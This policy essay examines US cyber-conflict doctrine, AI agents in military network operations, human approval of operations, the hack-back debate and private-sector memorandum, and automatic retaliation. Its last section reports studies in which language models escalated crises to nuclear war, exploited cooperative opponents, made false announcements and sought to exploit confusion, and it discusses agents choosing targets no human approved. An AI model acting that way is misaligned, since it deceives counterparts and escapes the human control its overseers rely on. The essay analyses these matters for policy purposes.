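Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory behind persistent engagement. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, and Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation* (2019), they observe that states' networks are always connected, so rivals are in constant contact. A threat of retaliation can't prevent thousands of small intrusions, none of which is worth a war. But rivals share an interest in staying below the level of armed attack, and each learns what the other will tolerate from its repeated moves, without any negotiation. They call this "agreed competition". On this view, a state escalates only when it goes beyond the range of behaviour both sides have come to expect, so an increase in activity within that range is not escalation.

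Jason Healey's *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) applies the engineering concept of feedback to American cyber operations. American planners assume that pushing back will produce negative feedback, leading adversaries to attack less. Healey thinks it might produce positive feedback, leading them to attack more, because they do not see themselves as the ones who started it. After Stuxnet and the Snowden documents, Iran or China could easily see an American operation "at the source" as another attack and respond with something worse. Healey does not claim to know which will happen, and he complains that the government had no plan for finding out.

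The two sides disagree mostly about whether adversaries can interpret the moves correctly. Tacit bargaining requires the other side to notice a move, attribute it to the right state and understand it. Covert operations through hijacked machines are poorly suited to this. When the Internet Research Agency went offline on election day, the timing made the message fairly clear. But an intruder found on a power company's network could be there to spy, to defend or to prepare for sabotage, and the tools may look the same in each case.

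Another problem for the theory is that eight years of contact do not seem to have put hospitals and power grids off limits. Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, told Congress that China is placing disruptive tools in the most sensitive American infrastructure, that its hackers persist even after discovery, and that they show China's intent to be "undeterred". A defender of the theory can answer that China has not used those tools. If the tacit limit is on using them, it is dangerous, since both sides keep the means to cross it within minutes.

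### What the counts of incidents show

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness made the first large attempt to count cyber incidents between rival states. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists* (2014) covers 126 pairs of rivals from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the pairs had fought in cyberspace, in about 110 incidents, most of which did little damage. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, uses a later version of the data, with 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. Most were espionage or low-level disruption, and when states responded, they generally did so at a similar or lower level. A newer version runs to 2020 and contains 429 incidents.

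In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested the narrower question of whether cyberattacks affect fighting on the ground. They compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks with that of 26,289 physical military operations in the Ukrainian conflict between August 2013 and February 2016. The cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the fighting, and the two sides did not seem to respond to each other's cyberattacks with cyberattacks of their own.

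The record counts against the more alarming predictions about cyber war, but it is much weaker evidence for defend forward, because most of the data predate the doctrine and the longest series includes only about two years of it. The lists also include only incidents that became public, and they may miss escalation that is covert or happens in another field, such as sanctions. Even a perfect list wouldn't show whether states held back because of agreed limits or for some other reason.

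Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offer a plausible alternative explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). They argue that states seldom escalate with cyberattacks because the attacks are poorly suited to it. Access to an important target takes months to prepare, and a software update can remove it. The effects are uncertain and usually temporary. A leader who wants to retaliate with more force within days will often have no attack ready.

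The effect of automation depends heavily on why states have been restrained. If they were keeping to agreed limits, faster tools need not change much, provided the software keeps to those limits too. But if states held back because good operations were slow and scarce, AI removes that restraint. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on Zero Energy suggest that the scarcity is ending.

### Agents for "network defense and disruption"

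White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) devotes one sentence to the subject. It promises the quick adoption and promotion of agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption." Agentic AI means systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal on their own. Defending a network can stay within it, but "disruption" in this strategy mostly means acting on an adversary's machines, and the sentence puts the two side by side without a word about who approves what. The strategy contains no rule on human approval anywhere. (It also promises incentives for companies to disrupt adversary networks, which an August 2026 memorandum turned into a programme.)

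The document, with about four pages of substance, was too short to settle such details. According to Ferren, of the Council on Foreign Relations, the National Cyber Director described it as a high-level statement of intent. Officials have instead given details in speeches and testimony, and these concern defence far more than disruption.

Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in public. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for particular jobs, such as network analyst. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the team had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents train in an isolated test environment, where people check their work and retrain them before gradually letting them operate in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank,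 who leads the command, said that none had strayed and that the command would reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents learn. He spoke of guardrails for attacking a network as well as for defending one.

So far this fits the approval rule, and is stricter than the rule requires, because people check the agents even at home. There is much less evidence about operations abroad. Sutton told Congress that AI would automate "lower risk" activities so people could concentrate on specialised work. This seems to draw a line between what AI may do alone and what it may not, but the testimony doesn't define "lower risk". Rudd lists exploitation (getting into other people's systems) among the tasks that AI is improving, and says many pilot projects already have operational effects. Neither official explained whether software may pick a foreign machine and act on it unprompted.

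The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the 2023 version still doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't settle this either.

Demand will push towards more automation. According to Otto, Sutton said in September that commanders were asking for far more cyber operations than the force could supply. Agents are the obvious way to close that gap, but they would also remove a restraint on states. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that the number of skilled operators has limited how much any state could do. Russia's operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as its initial technical resources ran out. The article also gives human control as one reason decades of hacking between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation, since people could pause or cancel an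 operation.

An agent could in principle keep to tacit limits better than a person, because it doesn't get angry or tired. But nobody has written the limits down. Operators learn them from experience and from their superiors' reactions, and an agent told to disrupt a group may find a method that no American has used before. The adversary can't tell whether the software came up with the method itself or Washington decided to escalate.

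### One order, several targets

Delegated authority is compatible in principle with the rule that a human must approve an operation, because NSPM-13 concerns which human may approve it. If the president delegates authority to the defence secretary, who delegates it to a general, the general's approval of a particular action satisfies both NSPM-13 and the approval rule.

A general may approve action against an opponent while software chooses which machines to target. For example, a commander with delegated authority might sign a 30-day order to disrupt a ransomware group, which an AI agent then carries out.

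| What the agent finds | Under the delegated order | Under the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| The control server that the commander saw in the file | Disable it | Disable it |
| A replacement that the group rented an hour ago | Disable it, since the order is against the group | Disable it only if the order described replacements precisely and allowed for them |
| A second replacement, hidden on a school's web server in an allied country | Probably disable it, unless the order excludes bystanders | Stop and ask |
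| Infected computers with a new version of the malware, on which nobody has tested the stop command | Probably send the command | Stop and ask |
| The same malware on the network of a partner that has invited the team to remove it | Remove it | Remove it, within the terms of the invitation |

A lawyer reviewing the operation afterwards would find a valid signature for every row. In the third and fourth rows, though, no person had considered the specific machine before the agent changed it. The share of such targets grows as attackers move more often, and TrickBot's operators were setting up new servers within days.

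Requiring a fresh signature each time need not bring back the delays of PPD-20. That process was slow because decisions went through the White House and several departments, whereas a duty officer at Cyber Command can satisfy the approval rule. If each of the 8,000 missions in 2025 had needed 40 minutes of such an officer's time, as in the hospital case, the total would have been about 5,300 hours, or a year's full-time work for three people. Ten times as many missions would take about thirty people. This estimate leaves out the work of preparing the files, and one mission may involve many machines, but it suggests that delegating approval to officers would solve most of the volume problem without delegating it to software.

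Someone more senior than a duty officer should approve the most dangerous operations. Just Security recommends executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents, on the model of covert action. For other operations, a revised NSPM-13 could say that only a person may hold delegated authority, and that an order to an agent must describe the permitted machines, cap their number and set a time limit. It could also require the agent to stop whenever its next target is in a country that the order doesn't name. A person, rather than the agent, should then decide whether to contact that country's government before going ahead. The Pentagon and the State Department argued over the same question in Glowing Symphony.

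## Deciding what private companies may do: the hack-back debate

An American company that did to a botnet what Cyber Command did to TrickBot would commit a federal crime. Politicians and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether to change the law. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which selected companies may break into foreign criminals' machines on the government's behalf.

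### Why hack-back is a crime in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, forbids entering a computer without authorisation or deliberately damaging one by sending it a program or command. This applies even to victims with good reasons for doing so. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and knows of a flaw in the gang's tools that it could use to send victims their decryption keys. Employees who used the flaw could go to prison.

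The penalties rise to life imprisonment if deliberate damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime*. People who suffer a loss can also sue under the act, so the dentist in the earlier example could claim damages from a power company that broke into the practice's computer. The August 2026 programme depends on the act's exemption for otherwise lawful police work.

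A second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, allows companies to monitor and defend their own systems but not to act on an attacker's. American law thus draws nearly the same line as the approval rule, but it forbids companies to act beyond that line at all. It may also be stricter than the rule about beacons. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a tracking file may break the law if it keeps reporting after a thief copies it to another machine.

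Companies can still ask a court for permission to act. In 2013 Microsoft, working with the FBI, used a civil seizure warrant against a botnet used to steal more than $500 million. A judge sees the evidence before the company acts, which gives bystanders real protection, but an American court order has little force over a server in a country that ignores it.

### A defence for victims

In 2017, Representative Tom Graves of Georgia proposed the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*, which would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's activity. Victims would have had to notify an FBI task force first, and the defence would have expired after two years. According to Pindrop, a security company, Graves also added an exemption for beacons that send back an intruder's location.

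Acalvio's *Hacking Back with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* lists the Act's limits. Defenders could not recklessly injure anyone or cause a financial loss above $5,000, endanger public health, persistently cut off someone's internet access, or touch government systems. They could only look around on an intermediary's computer. The power company could therefore have searched the dentist's computer for the attacker's trail, without changing anything there, and then disrupted the rented server.

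The company would have decided for itself whether to enter the dentist's computer, since the bill required it to notify the FBI but not to get a warrant. The bill dealt only with criminal charges under the CFAA, so the dentist could still have sued, and the dentist's own country could have prosecuted the company's staff or asked for their extradition.

Graves introduced the 2019 version of the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* with 15 co-sponsors from both parties. It got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

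### Letters of marque

The US Constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque, which once authorised private ships to seize enemy vessels and their cargoes. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona proposed reviving them to fight cybercrime. His bill was named after scam farms, the compounds where gangs run online fraud. It would have let the president commission private people to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad.

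Senator Mike Lee of Utah followed on 15 July 2026 with a bill aimed more directly at hacking. According to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), the president or a deputy could commission private persons to conduct operations against foreigners responsible for cyberattacks on Americans. Holders of a letter would have to post a bond, log everything they did, and do only what the mission needed. They could not knowingly act against US citizens. The president could take up to 15 percent of the assets they recovered to pay for bounties. The bill would also shield them from lawsuits over acts their letter authorised.

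Lee speaks of stealing from America's enemies and splitting the profits, which is a poor incentive for defence. A hacker paid from recovered assets will prefer to attack a rich gang with a badly guarded cryptocurrency wallet rather than a poor gang that is shutting down hospitals. A letter of marque is also a very broad form of standing approval, because the president chooses the hacker and the enemy, and the hacker then chooses which machines to target. The lawsuit shield would leave the dentist with nobody to sue in an American court.

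### The memorandum of August 2026

President Trump took a different course on 12 August 2026. The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) sets up a government programme that companies can join, but creates no general right to hack.

| Matter | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|
| Leadership | The National Coordination Center runs the programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security |
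| Companies | US firms, large or small, sign a contract with either department after checks on their skill, record, premises and staff; the Center reviews each firm at least once a year |
| Bond | The departments may demand at least $1 million, which a firm loses if it breaks its contract |
| Targets | Foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans or US interests and are not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction |
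| Approval | The directors review every operation and approve it in writing beforehand |
| Mistakes | A firm that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop and tell the Center |
| Liability | No promise of compensation or of protection from lawsuits |
| Automation | The Center should use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate |

The memorandum allows two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, the company secretly enters a computer to collect information that may help with a later attack. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. The two overlap a little, because surveillance may include temporary disruption that is not intended to make the equipment unusable. Both are external responses under the approval rule, and the memorandum likewise requires written approval for both.

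The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) treats this as an absolute ban. But the memorandum binds only the two directors, and its public part doesn't settle whether someone above them could approve such an operation.

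Americans get more explicit protection than foreign bystanders. The memorandum gives three examples of mistakes that require a company to stop: hitting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls. A company that hit a hijacked computer at a foreign dental practice would have to stop only if the approved plan had left that computer out. The directors should therefore state in every approval what the company may do to hijacked machines.

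The memorandum gives companies some protection from federal prosecution by describing the programme as part of lawful federal investigations, wording that Mayer Brown traces to the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement. Crowell's *License to Hack?* (2026) finds no protection from civil suits by innocent owners, and the government can't easily provide it by contract. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation, because doing so could commit money that Congress has not authorised. They can cover "unusually hazardous" risks, but the rules don't define the term, and agencies have usually applied it to work such as nuclear projects.

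Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that companies would be "buying a lot of risk without much protection". They have no discretion in following the government's directions, and it can't protect them from foreign law. They may also lose powers they have now, because some laws let a provider defend itself only when it is not acting for the government.

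The directors had until 11 October to issue operating procedures, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that on 15 October the administration was still moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The memorandum provided no new funding. Its first status report, due in February 2027, goes to two White House officials, and a classified annex governs much of the procedure, so the public may learn little about how the programme works in practice.

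### Whether this is hack-back

Law firms disagree about whether to call the programme hack-back. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a client alert from Wiley, says the memorandum does not authorise hack-back, because companies act only on the government's behalf and with its written approval. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) uses the term in its title and describes participants as striking at hackers on behalf of the victims.

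The two firms hardly differ on the facts. Wiley applies the term "hack-back" according to who holds the authority, and Cooley according to what is done to the attacker's machine and for whose benefit. The memorandum lets participating companies make commercial agreements with other businesses and use their threat information to propose operations, which gives Cooley's usage some support. A bank that has lost money to a gang could give its logs to such a company, which could propose breaking into the gang's server and, with the directors' approval, do it. The bank would get much of what hack-back's supporters want, but not the power to decide whether the operation goes ahead, which is the important difference for the approval rule.

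Companies may not carry out the intrusions themselves. The memorandum refers to authorising companies to conduct operations, but it empowers the directors to approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". Mayer Brown thinks this may mean that officials carry out the operations while companies find targets and build tools. If so, the programme would resemble the government's existing contracting.

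### What companies could add

The case for involving companies starts with the scale of cybercrime, of which the government can pursue only a small part. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra (2017), in *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration*, argued that private actors may have to take up active defence where the state can't or won't protect them.

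Companies also have much of what an operation needs. The attacks arrive on their networks, they run the cloud services and email systems that criminals abuse, and some have intelligence comparable to a state's, as *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. CSIS also expects the programme to open government work to small specialist firms that the current contracting system keeps out.

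This is a good argument for using companies' data and staff, but a weaker one for letting them decide. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox, speaking on the IST panel, called it "farcical" to suppose that companies can attribute attacks better than the National Security Agency. He is probably right about foreign spies. A bank may well know more than the agency about the gang that empties its customers' accounts, but it can share that knowledge without breaking into anyone's systems. The $20.8 billion in losses doesn't strengthen the case much either, because nobody has shown what share of it such operations would prevent.

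*Private Sector Cyber Defense*, by Wyatt Hoffman and Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, compares active cyber defence by companies with shipowners' active defences against pirates. Governments at first resisted the shipowners' measures, then grudgingly accepted them because they helped to deter attacks and filled a gap in protection. But a guard on deck defends the owner's ship against a boat in plain view, which is closer to defending one's own network than to entering a server that may belong to an uninvolved third party such as a school.

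### Wrong targets, spoiled cases and retaliation

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls hack-back "an incredibly dumb idea". In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) compares companies that strike back with a lynch mob, because they punish people whom no court has found guilty and may target the wrong person. He adds that states no longer issue letters of marque at sea and shouldn't start issuing them online.

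Schneier wrote this in April, four months before the memorandum, and it applies best to Lee's bill, under which private hackers would take property and keep a share. It applies less well to a government-approved operation that cuts a ransomware gang off from its server, since stopping an attack is not a punishment. But his point about courts still applies. The FBI needed a judge's approval to remove PlugX from American computers, while under the memorandum two officials can approve an operation against foreigners, unless another law requires a court's permission.

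Companies can also spoil investigations. Nick Leiserson of IST worries that a company might disrupt a gang just before prosecutors indict its members. The memorandum requires checks with other agencies to prevent this, but those checks use up the time that private help was supposed to save, and Leiserson doubts that the programme can be both coordinated and fast. He may be too pessimistic about slow-moving targets such as scam compounds, which will still be there after a week of consultation. Crowell warns that if suspects are prosecuted, defence lawyers might obtain a company's secret tools and question its staff in open court.

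The gangs may retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a botnet run by Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking group, the hackers flooded them with junk traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A company does not have the FBI's reputation to deter such attacks. CSIS reports that firms also fear for the physical safety of their staff, particularly if the programme has them target Mexican drug cartels. It wants the Justice Department and the FBI to have plans for protecting employees.

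Russia is the hardest case because its intelligence services protect and sometimes recruit criminals without fully controlling them. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives the example of Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the gang Evil Corp. According to the US Treasury, he worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, and carried out projects for the state while his organisation stole for profit.

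The memorandum puts a group off limits only if it is an institutional part of a government or works "wholly" under a government's direction. This exclusion is narrower than CSIS's reading, in which state-associated groups are off limits. Officials must assume that neither condition is met unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. A gang like Evil Corp could therefore be a permitted target. This presumption speeds up approval, but it also makes it more likely that an operation will hit a state by mistake.

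Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, sees an opportunity in letting companies hack back against a Russian gang, because Moscow would have to let the gang take the damage or admit a connection with it. He also warns that the consequences would be much worse if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake. CSIS suggests that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it, so that companies would not have to judge for themselves who is a legitimate target. CSIS also thinks that telling criminals from state hackers can take months, so the list would have to be ready before an attack and would leave out many new gangs.

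### Hoffman and Levite's limited measures

In *Self-Help in Cyberspace*, Hoffman and Levite (2019) propose a period of cautious experiment as a middle course between prohibition and Graves's bill. They thought the bill premature because nobody had good data on what active defence achieves. They also thought the existing law unsatisfactory, because some firms were already quietly selling aggressive services and Hoffman and Levite knew of nobody who had been prosecuted for it.

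One proposal would have the Justice Department publish the conditions under which it won't prosecute companies for hacking back. A company could act only to prevent, disrupt or limit an attack, to monitor a threat or to find out who was behind it. It could not harm the attacker or take revenge. It would need qualified staff, authorisation from top management, notice to the police, a plan for accidents and adequate ordinary security. Riskier measures would require more, such as insurance for damage to third parties. Insurers would then help regulate the practice by refusing to cover reckless firms.

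Their most interesting disagreement with the approval rule is about how much the network boundary should matter. They point out that the law judges physical self-defence by its circumstances, manner and purpose, while computer law relies almost entirely on whose network is affected. They would treat a beacon as uncontroversial even though it reports from the thief's machine. The approval rule can allow that too, if the beacon only reports an address. Their case is weaker for disruption, because a manager who is losing a million dollars an hour is a poor judge of how much risk the dentist should bear, and the insurer will know only what the company tells it.

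A home government's permission also doesn't bind foreign courts. Hoffman and Levite want states to agree on common standards, and note that the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise hacking only when it is "without right". That leaves room for a legal defence, but a company would need one in every country where it entered machines.

### When the contractor sends an AI agent

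The memorandum does not address AI agents that carry out operations. Its single sentence on automation is about how the Center runs the programme, and seems to refer to tasks such as sorting proposals. The requirement for written approval of every operation looks like the approval rule, but the public text doesn't define how much one "cyber operations package" may contain, so a package could cover one server or a whole gang.

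Suppose the directors approve a package to disrupt a gang's servers, and the contractor gives the job to an agent that finds the servers itself. Only the directors can authorise the company to act, so they are the approving humans, not an employee who starts or watches the agent. If the agent adds a server that the package neither named nor narrowly described, no human with authority has approved entering it.

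A careful contractor also has its own legal reasons to ask for an approval that lists the machines. If Bailey is right that a company keeps its protection only by following directions without discretion, then an agent that picks its own targets exercises discretion the company doesn't have. Raghavan and colleagues say that the software's autonomy is no excuse, and that the network operator, the developer and the organisation that deployed the agent could be liable. The United States would probably also be responsible for the result under international law, because the contractor acts under its control.

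The duty to stop after a mistake is less useful with an agent, because the duty begins only when the company discovers the mistake, and the agent may have entered fifty more machines by then. The contract should require the agent to halt before it enters any machine outside the package. The contract should also let the contractor's staff stop the agent at any time, but never let them add to its targets.

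Such limits will bring more requests back to the directors, who have little time. If each package took 40 minutes, as in the hospital case, a director who did nothing else could read 12 in an eight-hour day, or about 3,000 a year. It would be tempting to save time by approving larger packages or automating the review. In an automated review, a company's AI would fill in the Center's standard template, the Center's software would summarise it, and a director would sign the summary. A human would formally have approved every operation, but would have read only what two programs had written. It would be safer to appoint more officials with the power to approve, so that they have time to read the evidence.

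## Deciding whether retaliation should ever be automatic

In automatic retaliation, software strikes back at the apparent source of an attack as soon as it detects one. This removes the chance for an official to refuse, which exists even when officials sign requests without reading them. The approval rule therefore forbids automatic retaliation. The argument for allowing it is that attackers have more reason to hold back if nobody can call off the reply.

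### MonsterMind

The best-known plan for automatic retaliation became public in August 2014, when Wired published James Bamford's interview with Edward Snowden. The article described MonsterMind, a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) project to search internet traffic for the beginnings of foreign cyberattacks and block them before they entered the country. According to the passage quoted in Schneier (2014), *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, programs that detect and block attacks had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

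There is fair evidence that the NSA planned such a system, but not that it finished or used one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, Wired described the project as still "in the works". SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* cites a leaked document as evidence that the agency was developing the tool, but takes the details from Wired. The NSA declined to discuss them. "Fire back" could have meant anything from slowing a server down to wiping it.

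Snowden's main objection was that attacks can be spoofed. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also objected that the software would have to inspect virtually all private communications entering the country.

A further objection, from Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?* (2014), is that once the software has blocked an attack, there is no good reason for it to strike back without human oversight, even if it has found the right attacker.

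### Threats that nobody can call off

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, explained why giving up control can be useful. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve any more, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Nuclear threats have a similar credibility problem. A nuclear strike on another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so the adversary may not believe a leader who threatens one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system makes the threat more believable, because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless somebody programs it to.

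The usual example of automatic retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, although even it left the final decision to a person. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it didn't, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

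Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of help. Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned threats: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out. Respondents found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation strengthened the threat further in at least some respects in all three samples, though the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

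These results concern threats of nuclear war, and the theory applies poorly to cyberattacks. Breaking into a server in reply to a break-in is not suicidal, so a government has less need to prove that it would dare. It usually hesitates because it doesn't know who attacked, and automating the reply so that it can't be called off doesn't identify the attacker. Schelling's logic applies better when a government knows the attacker but fears a trade dispute or a wider conflict. But the reply then doesn't need to come within seconds, so the government could bind itself to respond after an investigation.

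### Weighing deterred attacks against wrong strikes

A simple model shows how accurate automatic retaliation would have to be. The commitment pays if

attacks deterred per year × loss from each > wrong strikes per year × cost of each.

Suppose that a country suffers four serious attacks a year, each costing it $100 million, and that automatic retaliation would reduce them to three. It would then save the country $100 million a year. Suppose also that each strike on the wrong party costs the country $300 million, because it harms bystanders, damages relations with their government and may bring a counterattack. With one wrong strike every two years, automatic retaliation would cost an average of $150 million a year, more than it saves. With one every three years, it would cost $100 million a year and break even.

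If the software answers all three of the remaining attacks each year, it makes nine justified strikes for every wrong one. Nine strikes in ten therefore have to hit the right party to break even, but at the ministry in the earlier example, fewer than one alarm in ten was real.

The model also overstates the case for automation, because it compares automatic retaliation with no retaliation at all. If strikes that a minister approves would already cut attacks from 4 to 3.25 a year, automation adds a benefit of only 25. One additional wrong strike every twelve years would cancel that benefit.

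Even a justified strike on the intended machine can hurt many other people. For example, Snowden said that NSA hackers tried to get into a major Syrian router in 2012, broke it by mistake and cut off internet access in Syria. He had the story second-hand from an intelligence officer.

Nobody knows the real values, and the number of attacks that retaliation would deter is the least certain. Someone who thinks automatic retaliation would prevent a catastrophic attack on the power grid could put the benefit far above 100. But other people can also raise the number of wrong strikes.

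### Provocation, secrecy and evasion

A third country, or a criminal group with a grudge, can exploit automatic retaliation to start a fight between two other countries. It forges an attack from one of them, and the other's software strikes back. In the model, one successful provocation a year causes a loss of 300, three times the gain from the commitment to retaliate. A government that investigates first is much less useful to a provocateur, who can't count on it to strike.

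Provocations also weaken deterrence. A state has a reason not to attack only if holding back spares it from punishment. If it expects to be struck for attacks that others have forged in its name, it gains less by holding back.

Keeping the system secret would make it harder to provoke, but would also prevent it from deterring anyone. MonsterMind could not have discouraged any foreign government before August 2014, because none was supposed to know about it. The film Dr. Strangelove satirises the same mistake. The Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but plans to announce it the following Monday, too late to deter the attack that sets it off.

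Publishing the trigger, however, helps attackers avoid retaliation. If a government announces that its software will strike any machine that sends more than a certain amount of hostile traffic to the power grid, an attacker can spread the traffic over more machines and keep each below the limit. The attacker can also work through a hospital's computers, which the government has probably programmed its software to spare.

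A government might therefore announce the system but keep the trigger secret. Attackers could still try to find the trigger by launching small attacks from hijacked machines until the system retaliated against one of them. The government would also have to convince attackers that the system works. A nuclear power can test a missile in public without making its other missiles useless, but a state that demonstrates its access to an adversary's network shows the adversary which vulnerability to fix.

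### What people did

RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of a relevant wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It imagined a conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and America's allies all had many autonomous systems. The Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives an account of the moves:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
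2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
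5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as the driver in Schelling's game of chicken throws away the steering wheel. The safest combination was people making the decisions and machines at the front, because losing machines would create less pressure to retaliate. The most dangerous was machines making the decisions while people were at risk. The cautious side was at a disadvantage, however, because China could choose when to escalate.

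This was one game, and its players might have acted differently on another day. In the Foundation's account, speed also seems to matter less than two other causes. The Americans misunderstood a move that an AI had suggested, and China treated destroying uncrewed craft as a minor act. Automatic cyber retaliation could go wrong in the same ways, because a strike on a server seems minor when nobody is near it, and the other side has to guess the intent behind an automated action.

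Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied escalation from cyber to conventional conflict in a 2019 survey experiment with Americans. They varied both the means and the effects of an attack, and found that people were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. Public opinion is only a rough guide to what leaders would do. But if people treat cyberattacks as less provocative than bombs, software that matches its reply to the damage alone would remove a restraint that people seem to have.

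### What language models did

In newer research, AI models make the decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models, now several generations old, run fictional countries in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

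In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested how models retaliate in a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. The same instruction to "respond appropriately" could therefore produce very different policies depending on which company supplied the model.

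*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) then examined nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but these announcements could be false.

Threats worked poorly, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included actual use as well as threats. Credibility did not prevent escalation either. When two copies of Claude played each other, each found the other highly credible, yet they escalated to nuclear weapons by turn 4. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or surrender.

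To represent accidents, the simulation also occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one without telling the opponent. This happened in 86 percent of the games. In both games in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had replaced a less violent but already extreme move. Players sometimes tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that the other side might now think it unpredictable and that this gave it an opportunity.

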